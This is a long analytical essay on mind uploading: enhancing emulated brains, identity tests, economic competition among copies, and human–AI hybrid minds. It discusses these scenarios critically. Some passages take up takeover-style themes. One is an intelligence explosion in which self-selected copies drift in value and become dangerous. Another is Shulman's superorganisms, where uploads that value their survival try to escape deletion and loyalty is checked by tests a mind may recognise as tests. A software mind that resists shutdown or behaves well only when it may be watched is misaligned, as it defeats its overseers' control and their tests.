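The evolutionary argument is weaker for uploads, however. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners have children when food was scarce, and those brains had to fit through a birth canal. An upload needs no food and is never born, so a change that would have used too much energy or made a hunter-gatherer's head too large at birth might improve an upload with little downside. This gives engineers a reason to look for improvements, but it does not show which changes to make.

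Software also makes it easier to experiment. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene argued that emulation would give access to every operation underlying a mind, so people could modify it gradually and tentatively. An engineer could undo a bad change by restoring an earlier copy, which a surgeon cannot do after removing the wrong tissue. Koene favours moving minds out of biology so that they can adapt to more environments, but accepted that human intelligence may depend on a finely tuned balance and that most modifications could endanger survival.

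### Adjusting chemistry and enlarging regions

Sotala suggests that an upload could reproduce the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic engineering by altering its emulated neurons. A real drug spreads through the whole body, whereas an engineer could change one type of receptor in one region and undo the change an hour later. Engineers might remove fatigue this way without deleting any memories, but they would need to know which settings produce fatigue and what else those settings do. Removing boredom, similarly, might make an upload less likely to give up on an approach that isn't working.

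Binder cites evidence beyond antidepressants and sedatives that small biochemical changes affect personality and thought. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects a person's cognitive style, and lack of sleep badly disrupts memory storage. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can sometimes still think and speak. Binder concludes that making someone substantially smarter would be a far larger intervention than any of these, and that its effects would be very hard to interpret.

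His evidence supports the claim that chemistry affects character better than the claim that every adjustment would go wrong. Millions of people take antidepressants and remain recognisably themselves. Modest chemical changes would probably alter an upload about as much as medication alters a patient. But they might also help no more than medication does, and no known drug turns an average lawyer into a brilliant one.

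A larger brain might gain more than a chemically adjusted one. Extra processors do not necessarily make a mind think faster, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a computation can run in parallel, even a thousand processors speed it up slightly less than tenfold. Sotala thinks a mind could also use the extra hardware to hold more in working memory and follow more trains of thought at once. He notes that larger brains tend to go with higher intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. Hanson considered it a good bet to add neurons to every region in the same proportion and then try different relative sizes for the regions, since evolution could not freely increase the number of parts.

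Changing the relative sizes of brain regions is riskier. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are often very sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon argues that some of their symptoms arise because the frontal cortex is too large relative to the rest of the brain, so its signals dominate. Others think they become good at talking because it is the mental skill they can practise most, though this doesn't explain the missing fear. If Deacon is right, enlarging a useful region could change someone's character without damaging any single part of the brain.

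Some patients recover abilities after severe brain injuries as other regions take over, so a brain might learn to use new tissue if engineers added it slowly. That could take years of subjective time, and nobody knows whether an adult brain could organise a large new area as well as a child's brain organises its own. A brain with twice as many neurons, each with the usual number of synapses, would need about twice the memory, so it would have to do more than twice the work to become cheaper per task.

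### Searching among altered copies

Engineers could improve a brain by trial and error without understanding it. Salamon argued that if evolution can try variations, so can people. Sotala describes a mind making thousands or millions of copies of itself, modifying each one differently, testing them over a long period and deleting any that did not improve.

A simple model shows how much this could gain. Suppose random changes leave average performance the same but spread the copies along a bell curve with standard deviation s. Some other trait that people value, such as kindness, varies among the same copies with standard deviation t, and its correlation with performance is ρ. If engineers test n copies and keep the best, the average results are

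gain in performance = c(n) × s

change in the valued trait = ρ × c(n) × t

where c(n) is how far the best of n draws from a standard bell curve lies above the mean. The table uses a correlation of −0.2, so copies that perform better tend to be slightly less kind.

| Altered copies tested | Gain in performance | Fall in kindness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 0.3t |
| 100 | 2.5s | 0.5t |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 0.6t |
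| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 1.0t |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured s, t or ρ for any brain. But in the model, repeating the search helps more than making it bigger, and two rounds of 100 copies raise performance more than one round of a million. If the gains keep adding up, five rounds of 100 raise performance by 12.5s and lower kindness by 2.5t, although nobody intended to change kindness.

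Real searches would do worse. Most random changes to a working brain are probably harmful, and if the average change lowers performance by s, the best of 100 gains only 1.5s. Tests are also imperfect, and if their scores correlate at 0.5 with job performance, the gain halves. Better tests take longer, and testing 100 copies at human speed for a month would cost about $2.9 billion at Binder's price. Many of those copies could be confused, distressed or insane, which is the strongest moral objection to the method.

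Engineers could protect kindness if they could measure it. In the same model, they could reject every copy that had become less kind and choose the best of the remaining 50 or so. Performance would still rise by about 2.1s, so protecting kindness would reduce the gain by less than a fifth. Protecting many traits would reduce it more. If ten unrelated traits each have an even chance of falling, only one copy in 1,024 keeps them all. Kindness and honesty are also hard to test in a mind that may realise it is being tested.

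Some writers on AI safety think that this kind of search could start an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next easier to find. Uploads would select altered copies of themselves for general intelligence, and the smarter copies would run the next round. Their values would drift because nobody would understand what most of the changes did, and the process could end in a mind as dangerous as a badly designed AI. The first volunteers might add to the danger, because people who agreed to let scanning destroy their brains and the search create many damaged copies of them would tend to be unusually willing to take risks.

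The same writers propose long gaps between rounds to give the improved minds time to work out how to prevent further drift. Another option is to stop after modest gains and have the smarter uploads design aligned AI. Both plans require everyone who can run such a search to cooperate.

An intelligence explosion would require each round of improvement to gain more than the last or take less time, and there are reasons to expect the opposite. Early rounds would use up the changes a brain can easily tolerate. Testing how a copy behaves over a subjective year would also take just as long for a smarter copy as for any other. Slow testing would give unaltered uploads, running at the same speed or faster, a chance to notice problems.

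### Redesigning the brain

Engineers who understood the brain could replace its methods with better ones. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. If the brain's methods are nearly as inefficient as the 1988 algorithms were, redesigning them could improve it far more than chemistry or training could.

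But the programmers who improved the planning software knew exactly what problem it had to solve, and nobody can write a comparable specification for a person. Sotala notes that it is unsettled whether intelligence in general follows from a compact theory or consists of many special tricks. If it consists of tricks, engineers would have to find and improve them one at a time.

Some of the brain's apparent defects may be part of what makes it human. Sotala mentions the theory that people evolved to hold socially useful beliefs, even false ones. For example, someone who is overconfident about a project may recruit allies more easily. Removing that bias could make an uploaded person better at forecasting but worse at friendship. Changes to motivation could do more damage. Koene warns that a mind without a fixed purpose based on its drives might become passive, kill itself, or lose out to minds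 with a stronger interest in survival.

### Three tests of what remains

The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to judge whether an altered mind continues the original person. He counted direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as normally hold from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 70 may have little in common with the girl she was at seven, but such a chain links them. Parfit thought these relations mattered more than strict identity, which cannot hold between one original and two separate copies.

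Another test is whether the upload still aims at what the original person cared about. The upload's own approval of a change is weak evidence. In Sotala's example, an upload ends its distress over dead friends by making itself believe that they are alive, and may then not want its old state back. The original person's judgement is better evidence. Yudkowsky, for example, would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. However, most adults are glad that they no longer have the values they had at 15, so a fair test has to allow for changes that come from experience and argument.

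We could also judge whether an upload is still human by the traits that humans share, rather than by its resemblance to a particular person. Yudkowsky notes that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. *Technology will destroy human nature* adds less obvious traits that technology might remove, including the experience of free will. A mind that always knew the best way to satisfy its desires, and had the willpower to follow it, might never feel that it was choosing.

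| Change | Continuous with the original? | Same values? | Human psychology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster running | Yes | Yes at first, with ordinary change over subjective years | Yes, given company |
| Copying the best-trained version | Yes, though other copies are too | Usually, depending on the training | Yes |
| Restoring a fresh state | Yes, except for the deleted shifts | Yes | Yes, though it leads an unusual life |
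| Adjusting chemistry | Usually | Mostly, if the changes are small | Yes, within the normal human range |
| Enlarging regions | Probably, if the change is slow | Uncertain | Uncertain beyond normal human sizes |
| Searching over altered brains | Probably after one round | Only as far as tests protect them | Doubtful after many rounds |
| Redesign | Only if engineers preserve memory and character | Possible | Not necessarily |

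Continuity is the easiest test to pass by changing gradually. Suppose each round of changes preserves 90 per cent of an upload's memories, intentions and traits. Each version is then strongly connected to the one before, in an unbroken chain back to the scanned person. After 20 rounds, however, only about 12 per cent of the original connections remain. Continuity alone would therefore allow a person to turn into almost anything, so anyone who wants to preserve more than a line of descent should also measure how much each version directly shares with the scanned person.

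The tests can also give conflicting results. A redesigned upload might keep its promises and its love for its children while losing fear, boredom and the feeling of making a choice. An upload altered by careless search might have every normal human emotion but no interest in its children. Most people would probably prefer the redesigned upload as a parent, although it is less human. Salamon warned that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them, but this is a disaster only if the brains also lose the parts people value.

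### Could the gains match a designed system?

Uploads would start far behind AI on cost. Binder's estimates imply that an hour of an upload's time would be at least 1,250 times as expensive as an hour of a current AI instance.

Suppose restoring a fresh state triples the work an upload does per chip, and the best-trained person does five times as much as an average one. These two gains would cut Binder's 1,250-fold gap to about 83-fold. If one standard deviation in the search model is worth 10 per cent more output, each round of 100 copies raises output by about 27 per cent, and closing the rest of the gap takes 19 rounds. With a month of testing per round at human speed, the search would last more than a year and a half. By then, a trait that lost half a standard deviation each round would have fallen by more than nine standard deviations. Every number here except Binder's ratio is invented,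 but smaller gains per round would make the search take even longer, and the calculation assumes that designed AI does not improve in the meantime.

Designed AI also has an advantage in how it improves. The training procedure for today's networks calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the result, and adjusts all the connections together. A blind search over brains shows only which whole copy did best. Engineers might adapt the training procedure to emulated neurons, but a brain's chaotic activity would make the calculation unreliable over long periods. Training a brain to do nothing but perform a job would also soon erase the person. Yudkowsky had a somewhat different advantage in mind. He imagined an AI that could check changes to its own code by mathematical proof, so that its goals stayed the same through many modifications. Developers cannot do this for today's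 trained networks, which are also tangled and hard to understand.

Chalmers argued that improving brain emulation would not obviously lead to greater intelligence, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same mind. He allowed that people might modify emulated brains, learn from them how thinking works, or run them faster so that the emulations could design something better. In part of his chapter, reprinted on a blog as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that some way of augmenting humans might turn out to be easier and safer than AI.

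Large gains would probably require redesigning the brain, and engineers who understood it well enough to do that could use much of the same knowledge to build a mind from scratch. They would have little economic reason to start with a scanned person, whose memories and character they would have to preserve. But someone who wanted to survive as part of the new mind might pay for the extra work.

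## Would competition among uploads change what they are?

Uploads could lose much of their human character as a population without anyone redesigning a brain. If employers copy some people far more than others, the mix of uploads changes even if each individual stays the same. How far this goes depends on how hard uploads have to compete, and on whether an emulation era lasts long enough for change to continue after employers first select whom to copy.

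### A few people fill the labour market

An upload is worth copying if the copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose every copy costs $10 an hour to run, and Ana can check 12 pages of contracts an hour while Ben can check 11. At $2 a page both earn over $20 an hour, so both make copies, and the extra workers push the price down. At 91 cents a page Ben's copies barely cover their costs. Ana's still make a profit, so she keeps copying until the price falls to about 83 cents. Ben's copies then earn $9.17 an hour, less than they cost to run, so Ana's copies end up with all the work because she is 9 per cent faster.

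Hanson concluded in 1994 that a large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of one person. In his book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human. If there were a trillion uploads, each of those 1,000 originals would have about a billion copies, and the other eight billion or so humans would have few or none.

The market would select uploads for their values as well as their skill. As wages fell, the uploads still willing to copy themselves would be those who, in Hanson's words, "value life even when life is hard". He expected investors to speed up this selection by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay a loan.

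Attitudes to death would change in a similar way. Suppose a copy costs $100 to set up for a speculative job, fails nine times in ten and earns $2,000 otherwise. A thousand such copies cost $100,000 and bring in about $200,000, but about 900 of them run out of money and lose their hardware. Many people would refuse to make copies on those terms. Others would regard each failed copy as no worse than an evening they were too drunk to remember, and their lineages would grow richer. Alexander points out in his Slate Star Codex review that it hardly matters which view is correct, because the people who don't mind deletion will volunteer and the rest will fall behind economically.

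Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favor the uploads with the highest long-term financial return. Uploads that copied themselves wildly would become numerous at first but later lose ground, because they would have spent money that other lineages had invested. He expected the winners to give up "frills" but keep any leisure that made them work better.

Caplan doubted that such people would still have much personality. He expected employers to choose humble workaholics, and he argued in another Econlib post (2016) that most people would feel little sympathy for uploads and that the law would reflect this. Biological humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so he thought a large majority of uploads would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Hanson replies in his book that slavery would bring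 little profit when free uploads already worked for barely more than their running cost. He expects the successful clans to be smart, conscientious and agreeable, and more often married and religious than people today.

Hanson's reply weakens the motive for slavery, but an employer who pays wages may also prefer a docile worker. His list of traits is based on what correlates with productivity now, among people who go home in the evening, and it may not hold for the most extreme thousand out of billions. Still, both men describe people who already exist. A population drawn from them would vary much less than humanity does, but each member would have a human mind.

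### Bostrom's outsourcers and joyless workers

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued against the comfortable view that evolution tends towards richer and more valuable forms of life. Evolution favours whatever reproduces best in current conditions, and he described two ways in which the forms of life it favours might come to lack everything we care about.

In one scenario, that of the mindless outsourcers, uploads hand their thinking over to specialised modules piece by piece. The modules may have no experience, and once they have replaced enough of the mind, there may be nobody left whose experience counts. The economy could still produce impressive science and technology, with no one to enjoy them. *Technology will destroy human nature* lists our present inability to outsource our thinking in this way among the limits that have so far preserved human nature. Bostrom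 later added that minds which outsourced much of their thinking would also become less distinct as individuals, according to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of his 2014 book.

The scenario depends on four conditions. Mental functions have to be separable, with interfaces standard enough for one supplier's module to work in many minds. The assembled system has to outperform a whole human mind even after the overhead of joining the parts. Consciousness has to depend on the functions that are lost, which nobody can establish without a theory of consciousness. And competition has to be so intense that a mind cannot keep doing its own thinking for its own sake and still survive.

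In Bostrom's other scenario, uploads remain conscious but no longer have fun. People evolved to enjoy play, music, jokes, love and idle conversation because these once helped them to survive and have children. In an upload economy, the fittest worker might be one who did repetitive work without pause and wanted nothing else. Bostrom considered the hope that uploads might keep such pastimes if they still had to impress one another, since people sing and joke partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake. But an employer who can test a copy, or inspect the record of a million others, doesn't need these displays to judge its abilities.

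This scenario assumes that enjoyment adds little to productivity, but the evidence for that is mixed. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warned readers against judging an upload's happiness by asking how they would feel in its place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but the uploads doing the work would come from those who took to it best. If contented people work harder, selection favours contentment, but not necessarily variety, friendship or the other things that make a contented life worth having.

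The scenario also assumes that no slack remains. Hanson expects most uploads to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, for wages within about a factor of four of their hardware cost. He expects them to spend their free time in very comfortable virtual surroundings and to still have romance. Their lives would be hard but include plenty of fun. Bostrom's outcome would require competition to go well beyond what Hanson describes.

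### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

If the pressure is as strong as Bostrom feared, good intentions won't protect uploads from it. Even if 99 uploads in 100 refuse to give up their leisure, the remaining one can undercut them, and its copies will soon outnumber theirs. A country that protects leisure by law faces the same problem when it competes with one that does not.

Bostrom therefore proposed using a singleton to tax or restrict minds that lacked the valued traits and subsidise those that had them, until lives with some fun in them were at least as successful as lives without. The singleton could be a democratic world government rather than a dictatorship, and many different ways of life could flourish under it, provided that nothing inside or outside it could overturn the rules.

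Hanson (2008), in an essay on space colonisation, agreed with the underlying logic, writing that our descendants' personalities depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, because selection would determine those personalities under uncoordinated competition. He and Bostrom differ on whether to prevent that. A singleton would have to identify the traits worth keeping, measure them in minds with strong reason to fake them, and collect the tax everywhere. If it made a mistake, there would be no rival to show that something else worked better. The argument for a singleton is therefore no stronger than the argument that unregulated competition ends in one of Bostrom's two scenarios.

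### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition might itself produce the coordination Bostrom wanted. A superorganism, in his sense, is a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as cells do for a body or worker ants for a colony.

Shulman's argument begins with giving short tasks to rested copies and deleting them afterwards. If a job took longer than a copy stayed fresh, the copy could first learn what the job required. The group would then save that state and use it for the next stretch. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on any task that took under an hour. The group could also run large training experiments and delete the failures. An upload that cared about its own survival would try to escape, so these gains would go mainly to uploads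 that accept deletion.

The same procedure could also produce trustworthy staff. A group could put one saved upload through long psychological tests and staged temptations until it understood that upload's loyalties. Every copy would start with those loyalties, and the group would delete each copy before experience changed them. Hundreds of millions of police officers or officials could have the same unchanging motives.

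Some people might agree to have one copy of themselves deleted while another lives on. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. As he acknowledged, the survey did not ask about deleting one of two copies, but it suggests that many people have a broad idea of survival. Others might accept deletion for a cause. For example, a soldier might be willing to die for her country, and to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Even an upload that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about each other, since it would value them all equally.

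Superorganisms then displace individual uploads through market competition, much as Ana displaced Ben. With wages close to running costs, a modest advantage lets a superorganism bid hardware away from individuals who live on their wages. It also has an advantage in selling improved workers. Ordinary uploads with a valuable new skill might copy themselves until the skill earned almost nothing, or pirates might copy them. Members of a superorganism could hold back from copying themselves without a court forcing them to.

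A government could ban all this, but Shulman thought a country that allowed it might gain a decisive economic lead within weeks. He also considered a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary individuals would be appalled at those odds, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved states.

Superorganisms might also merge their rule peacefully. Two that distrusted each other could send teams of inspectors, with copies from both sides, to watch for treaty violations. The teams would return to their saved states at intervals, so that neither side could use what its inspectors had learned to plan an attack. Enough such treaties would amount to a singleton. Shulman saw this as both an opportunity and a danger, because the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

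### Hanson's reply

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepted that related uploads would cooperate well but denied that this leads to groups on the scale of a civilisation. In nature and in human organisations, values match closely within a single brain or a small team and much less within a species or a nation. He argued that if shared values were as easy to achieve and as useful as Shulman supposed, large systems should already have more of them.

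One reason they do not, he suggested, is that a mind's values may be mixed up with its skills and habits, rather than stored in a small file that can be copied into every part of a large system. The values would then change as each part adapts to local conditions. Sharing values also does not guarantee good coordination, since people who want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it, or fail to learn what the others are doing.

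Deleting every copy after a short time would also waste what the copies learned. Suppose three copies of one upload each spend a year on a different field of law, one on patents, one on divorces and one on tax. There may be no way to merge their minds afterwards. If the group keeps only one copy, it loses the other two specialists. The copy with the best average across the three fields may be worse in each field than that field's best specialist.

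Hanson thought that property and contracts would bring most of the gains Shulman described at less cost. Before a copy is made, the original can agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that it will end when the copy can no longer pay its way. The copy only has to tolerate this agreement, without needing to love the group. A legal system would have to protect uploads from theft by other people's copies anyway, and protecting copies of the same person from each other would cost little more.

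Hanson and Shulman disagree less about deletion than this exchange suggests. In Hanson's own book, short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", do most of the work and cut costs by a factor of two or three. Like Shulman, he expects people to accept this arrangement. For everyday productivity, the remaining question is what would keep a spur from resisting deletion, and a contract looks sufficient wherever somebody can enforce it by switching off the hardware.

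Hanson's objection about lost learning applies well to a group with a single saved state, but less well to one that keeps thousands, each trained for a different job, as Shulman's method of saving states along the way allows. Such a group would have to test every specialist's loyalty separately, and its specialists might come to want different things. Nobody knows how quickly that would happen or how well tests would detect it. Hanson gives one reason to expect the tests to work, which is that uploads always have a reason to behave if they can never rule out being in a simulated test.

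Shulman's argument is hardest to answer where no court has power, as between hostile states, but his war example leaves out countries that stay out of the war. If the attacker loses 90 per cent of its people along with the hardware they ran on, it needs 3.3 doublings to recover its former size. By then, a neutral country that was its equal before the war is ten times its size. Contempt for casualties helps a superorganism threaten its rivals, but unless it captured a great deal of working hardware, losses like these would set it back much more than routine deletion does.

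Superorganisms could both ease and worsen Bostrom's worry. Fresh copies keep values fixed inside the group, perhaps better than any human institution has managed. But competition between groups would reward whichever took the most risks with its members' minds, and Shulman warned that this could leave a population that earlier generations would consider worthless. He hoped to avoid this by carefully choosing the first uploads for benevolence.

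### Could values survive without paying their way?

A value can survive competition if it puts its holders at almost no disadvantage. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman imagined two civilisations colonising the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at full speed and start creating happy lives only once there was nowhere left to colonise. If the extra instructions their probes had to carry slowed them by a trillionth, they would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years, less than the random delays of the journey. Digital error correction could protect the instructions on the way.

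Hanson replied in the comments that the plan works if the colonists are patient, but that it takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that one can program self-control into a probe. This is harder with uploads, because they have human impulses. An upload that loved music could work without a break for a subjective century and plan to listen afterwards, and selection would not favor removing its love of music. But deferral would protect an upload's long-term aims much better than its way of life, because people want most of their pleasures soon. They want company this week, and someone who has gone without it for decades may no longer want it.

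### How many doublings would it take?

Suppose one lineage makes up a thousandth of the population and multiplies g times as much as its rivals during each doubling of the economy. After n doublings,

ratio of its members to everyone else = (1/999) × g^n

| Growth relative to rivals in each doubling (g) | Doublings until it is half the population |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 694 |
| 1.1 | 72 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
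| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 |

If the population doubled once a month, a lineage that grew twice as fast as the rest would make up half of it after ten months. That is well within the year or two that Hanson's book gives the era, but it would take up all of his separate ten-month estimate. To reach half in an era of five doublings, the lineage would have to grow almost four times as fast as the rest. If Ana's 9 per cent edge only made her lineage grow 9 per cent faster, it would need about 80 doublings.

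In the earlier example she needed far less, because rented hardware went to whoever could pay for it and customers switched at once. Investors could also choose the likely winners before copying began. The initial sorting of people might therefore take only a doubling or two. Later changes would probably be slower, because established workers have advantages that a newcomer's talent does not outweigh. Hanson expects whole teams to be copied together, and the leading clans to know one another well and discriminate against rarer ones. Firms would build their jobs around personalities whose faults they knew. In the *Variations* chapter of *The Age of Em*, uploads find most of the useful adjustments to their minds in an early burst. Later adjustments add little, and the top few clans slowly increase their share.

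Ageing also limits drift, because younger saved copies would replace uploads that had grown inflexible, so a lineage can't accumulate changes from experience indefinitely. Even if the era lasted many subjective centuries, a worker at its end would probably still remember a human childhood.

Culture has no such limit. Attitudes to work, war and family changed enormously as foragers became farmers and farmers became office workers, though their brains stayed much the same. Uploads could likewise end up with values that shock us while keeping a fully human psychology. But the outsourcing that Bostrom feared requires engineers who can take a mind apart and replace its pieces. In Hanson's 1994 account, the emulation era ends when people can modify brains that heavily, so this loss would come at the end of the era or after it.

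All these pressures assume that uploads compete mainly on cost. If designed AI came first and uploads made their living serving customers who wanted a human mind, the market would reward people who seemed warm, funny and recognisably human. Designed AI would also share the advantages Shulman describes. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar at Oxford, Shulman (2010) applied the same reasoning to any software able to replace human workers. Anyone running uploads would have to find people willing to be deleted after an hour's work, whereas the makers of designed AI could try to build systems that didn't object.

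## Would hybrid minds keep their human part?

An upload that cannot match designed AI could try joining with it to form a hybrid mind, in which emulated brain tissue and designed modules work together. A hybrid might keep up with designed AI for a time, but its owner could then compare what each part costs with what a designed replacement would cost. The human part would probably last only if somebody valued it for more than the work it did.

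### Four kinds of hybrid

The loosest hybrid is an upload that uses AI as a tool. An uploaded lawyer might send a contract to an AI system, read the answer and decide what to do, as a biological lawyer can today. They communicate only in words and pictures, so her brain stays as it was, and she can switch to a better system overnight.

In a wired hybrid, engineers connect designed modules directly to the upload's neurons. The module's answer would come to the lawyer much as a memory does, so she would no longer read it.

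A designed system might also contain parts taken from emulated brains. A developer who needed good vision could copy an upload's visual cortex and leave out the rest. The system would then rely on part of a human brain, but it would contain nobody's memories or wishes.

Several uploads could also join into one mind, which *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) calls a coalescence. This could range from an occasional exchange of information to a full merger, in which each mind can consciously recall whatever any of the others knows. A coalescence needs no designed parts, so it puts the separate people in it at risk rather than the human part of the mind.

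### What a connection has to do

A module wired into a brain has to read signals from neurons and send signals back. Something must also translate between the way the brain represents, for example, a contract clause and the way the module does. Because a brain keeps changing, the brain and the module both have to keep learning after engineers connect them.

Even reading and writing signals is hard in a living brain. The brain's two halves are joined by 200 to 250 million fibres, and cutting them leaves two minds with separate knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola therefore estimate that joining two minds would take a similar number of links, "probably at least millions". Current implants have hundreds or thousands.

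In an upload, a link between neurons is an entry in a computer's memory. If Albert and Bob run on the same machine, connecting a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's may be no different from connecting two of Albert's own. The extra traffic would also be small. If 200 million fibres joined the two brains, and each fired once a second and reached a thousand synapses, they would add 200 billion signals a second to the roughly 170 trillion that one brain already handles, or about 0.1 per cent.

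Learning would take longer. Sotala and Valpola imagine an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex that works the way the cortex does. They think the cortex could learn to use it because most cortical areas seem able to process any kind of information. When surgeons rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area developed visual representations. Adults who receive camera images through a device on the tongue feel tickling at first and later something like seeing. But each area has to learn from experience how to process the new signals, so they expect integration to take months or even years.

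An upload running at five times human speed could complete a year of this in about ten weeks. At Binder's price of $40,000 an hour, the hardware would cost about $70 million, though engineers could then copy the finished hybrid. They would also need an emulation that can learn, because an upload with fixed synapses could never get used to its module. Chueh, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Metaplasticity and continual learning* that people master a brain implant through several kinds of change in their neurons, on timescales from seconds to days.

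### What implants showed in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result in reading signals from the brain comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with paralysis who had 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a program estimated which speech sounds he was trying to make, and a language model turned the sounds into likely words. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, averaging 56 words a minute. He rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

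The program recalibrated itself in the background as his brain signals shifted. He adapted too, switching from trying to speak aloud to mouthing words silently. He found this less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50.

That is remarkable for someone who cannot otherwise speak clearly, but it is slower than ordinary conversation. The same man moved a cursor at 2.9 bits a second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, citing the company's own figures from January 2026, reports that a healthy person with a mouse manages 8 to 10 bits a second and that several Neuralink users have reached that range. So far, a direct connection carries about as much information as a hand on a mouse, so a healthy person would gain little over using AI as a tool.

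These systems also work without a general theory of the brain. *Brain-computer interfaces*, a 2026 article, explains that the activity of neurons involved in a task such as moving an arm varies together, so a few underlying factors may describe most of it. The decoder only has to find those factors. A lawyer's judgement of whether a witness is lying may not reduce to so few factors, and nobody has tried to read such a judgement from an implant.

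Writing signals into the brain is less advanced than reading them. In *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (2025), Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues pressed on the hands of three people with spinal cord injuries, then stimulated their brains in two ways to recreate the touch. In one, the current rose and fell with the pressure. The other imitated the bursts of brain activity that occur when a real touch begins and ends. The second felt more like the real press than the first on 32 per cent of single electrodes and 75 per cent of four-electrode groups. A module would probably also have to follow the brain's own patterns, and researchers don't know what those patterns are for most kinds of thought.

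The closest anyone has come to a wired hybrid is an experiment on two monkeys. Mishler, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network*, recorded a few neurons in each animal and fed their signals into simulated neurons on a chip. When a simulated neuron reached its threshold, it triggered a small current that could make one of the real neurons fire. The loop changed the real neurons' activity in ways that the team's model predicted well. But the chip supported at most eight real and simulated neurons in total, and the team did not train the network to perform any task.

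Uploads would avoid many of these difficulties. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drift in implant signals to electrodes that move, tissue that grows around them, ageing devices and real changes in the person. Only the last would affect an upload. Engineers could also test a connection on thousands of copies, whereas most of the present evidence, according to the review, comes from one patient or a handful.

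### Replacing one part at a time

Once engineers can connect modules to an upload, they can also use them to replace parts of its brain. Suppose a region costs h an hour to emulate, a designed module that does the same job costs d, and keeping the two sides connected costs j. An owner who cares only about cost will replace the region whenever

d + j < h

and will repeat the calculation for every other region as designed parts improve. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario follows this process to its end.

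On Binder's figures, a region with 1 per cent of the synapses costs about $400 an hour to run. A module that needs 16 chips costs $32, so replacing the region saves money as long as the connection costs less than $368 an hour. A region with 0.05 per cent of the synapses costs only $20, so replacing it with the same module would lose money. Owners might therefore keep the smallest regions on cost alone, at least until somebody builds modules that need less than a chip. But an owner who kept only those regions might be left with too little to amount to a person.

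The upload might not notice the change. Sotala and Valpola point out that people are unaware of where in the brain their thinking happens, and that long-term memories move from one region to another without anyone feeling it. They conclude that having an exocortex do part of one's thinking "would not feel like anything in particular". That is reassuring for a patient whose brain is failing, but an upload could not rely on its own experience to know when to stop.

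A module could also gain influence without replacing anything. In the theory of attention that Sotala and Valpola use, different areas of the cortex favour different interpretations of a situation, and the one with the most support from other areas wins. An exocortex becomes part of the mind when it has enough connections to change which one wins. If it is faster and has better information than the tissue around it, it may determine the outcome most of the time, and the original brain would mostly adopt its interpretations.

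### How a slow core limits the whole

Speed adds to the pressure to replace the human core. Suppose a job takes an upload 100 hours, and designed modules take over everything except 5 hours of thinking by the core. If the modules run 10 times faster than the tissue they replaced, the other 95 hours shrink to 9.5 and the whole job takes 14.5. Even faster modules can't bring the total below 5 hours. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it also restricts how much a mind can gain from extra processors.

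| Speed-up of the modules | Hours for the whole job | Speed-up of the whole | Core's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14.5 | 6.9 times | 34% |
| 100 times | 5.95 | 16.8 times | 84% |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 | 19.6 times | 98% |
| No limit | 5 | 20 times | 100% |

However fast the modules become, the hybrid mind can never run more than 20 times faster. Speeding up the modules from 100-fold to 1,000-fold gains the owner very little, while removing the core would let the job run at the modules' full speed. The owner therefore has more to gain from replacing the core as the modules get faster.

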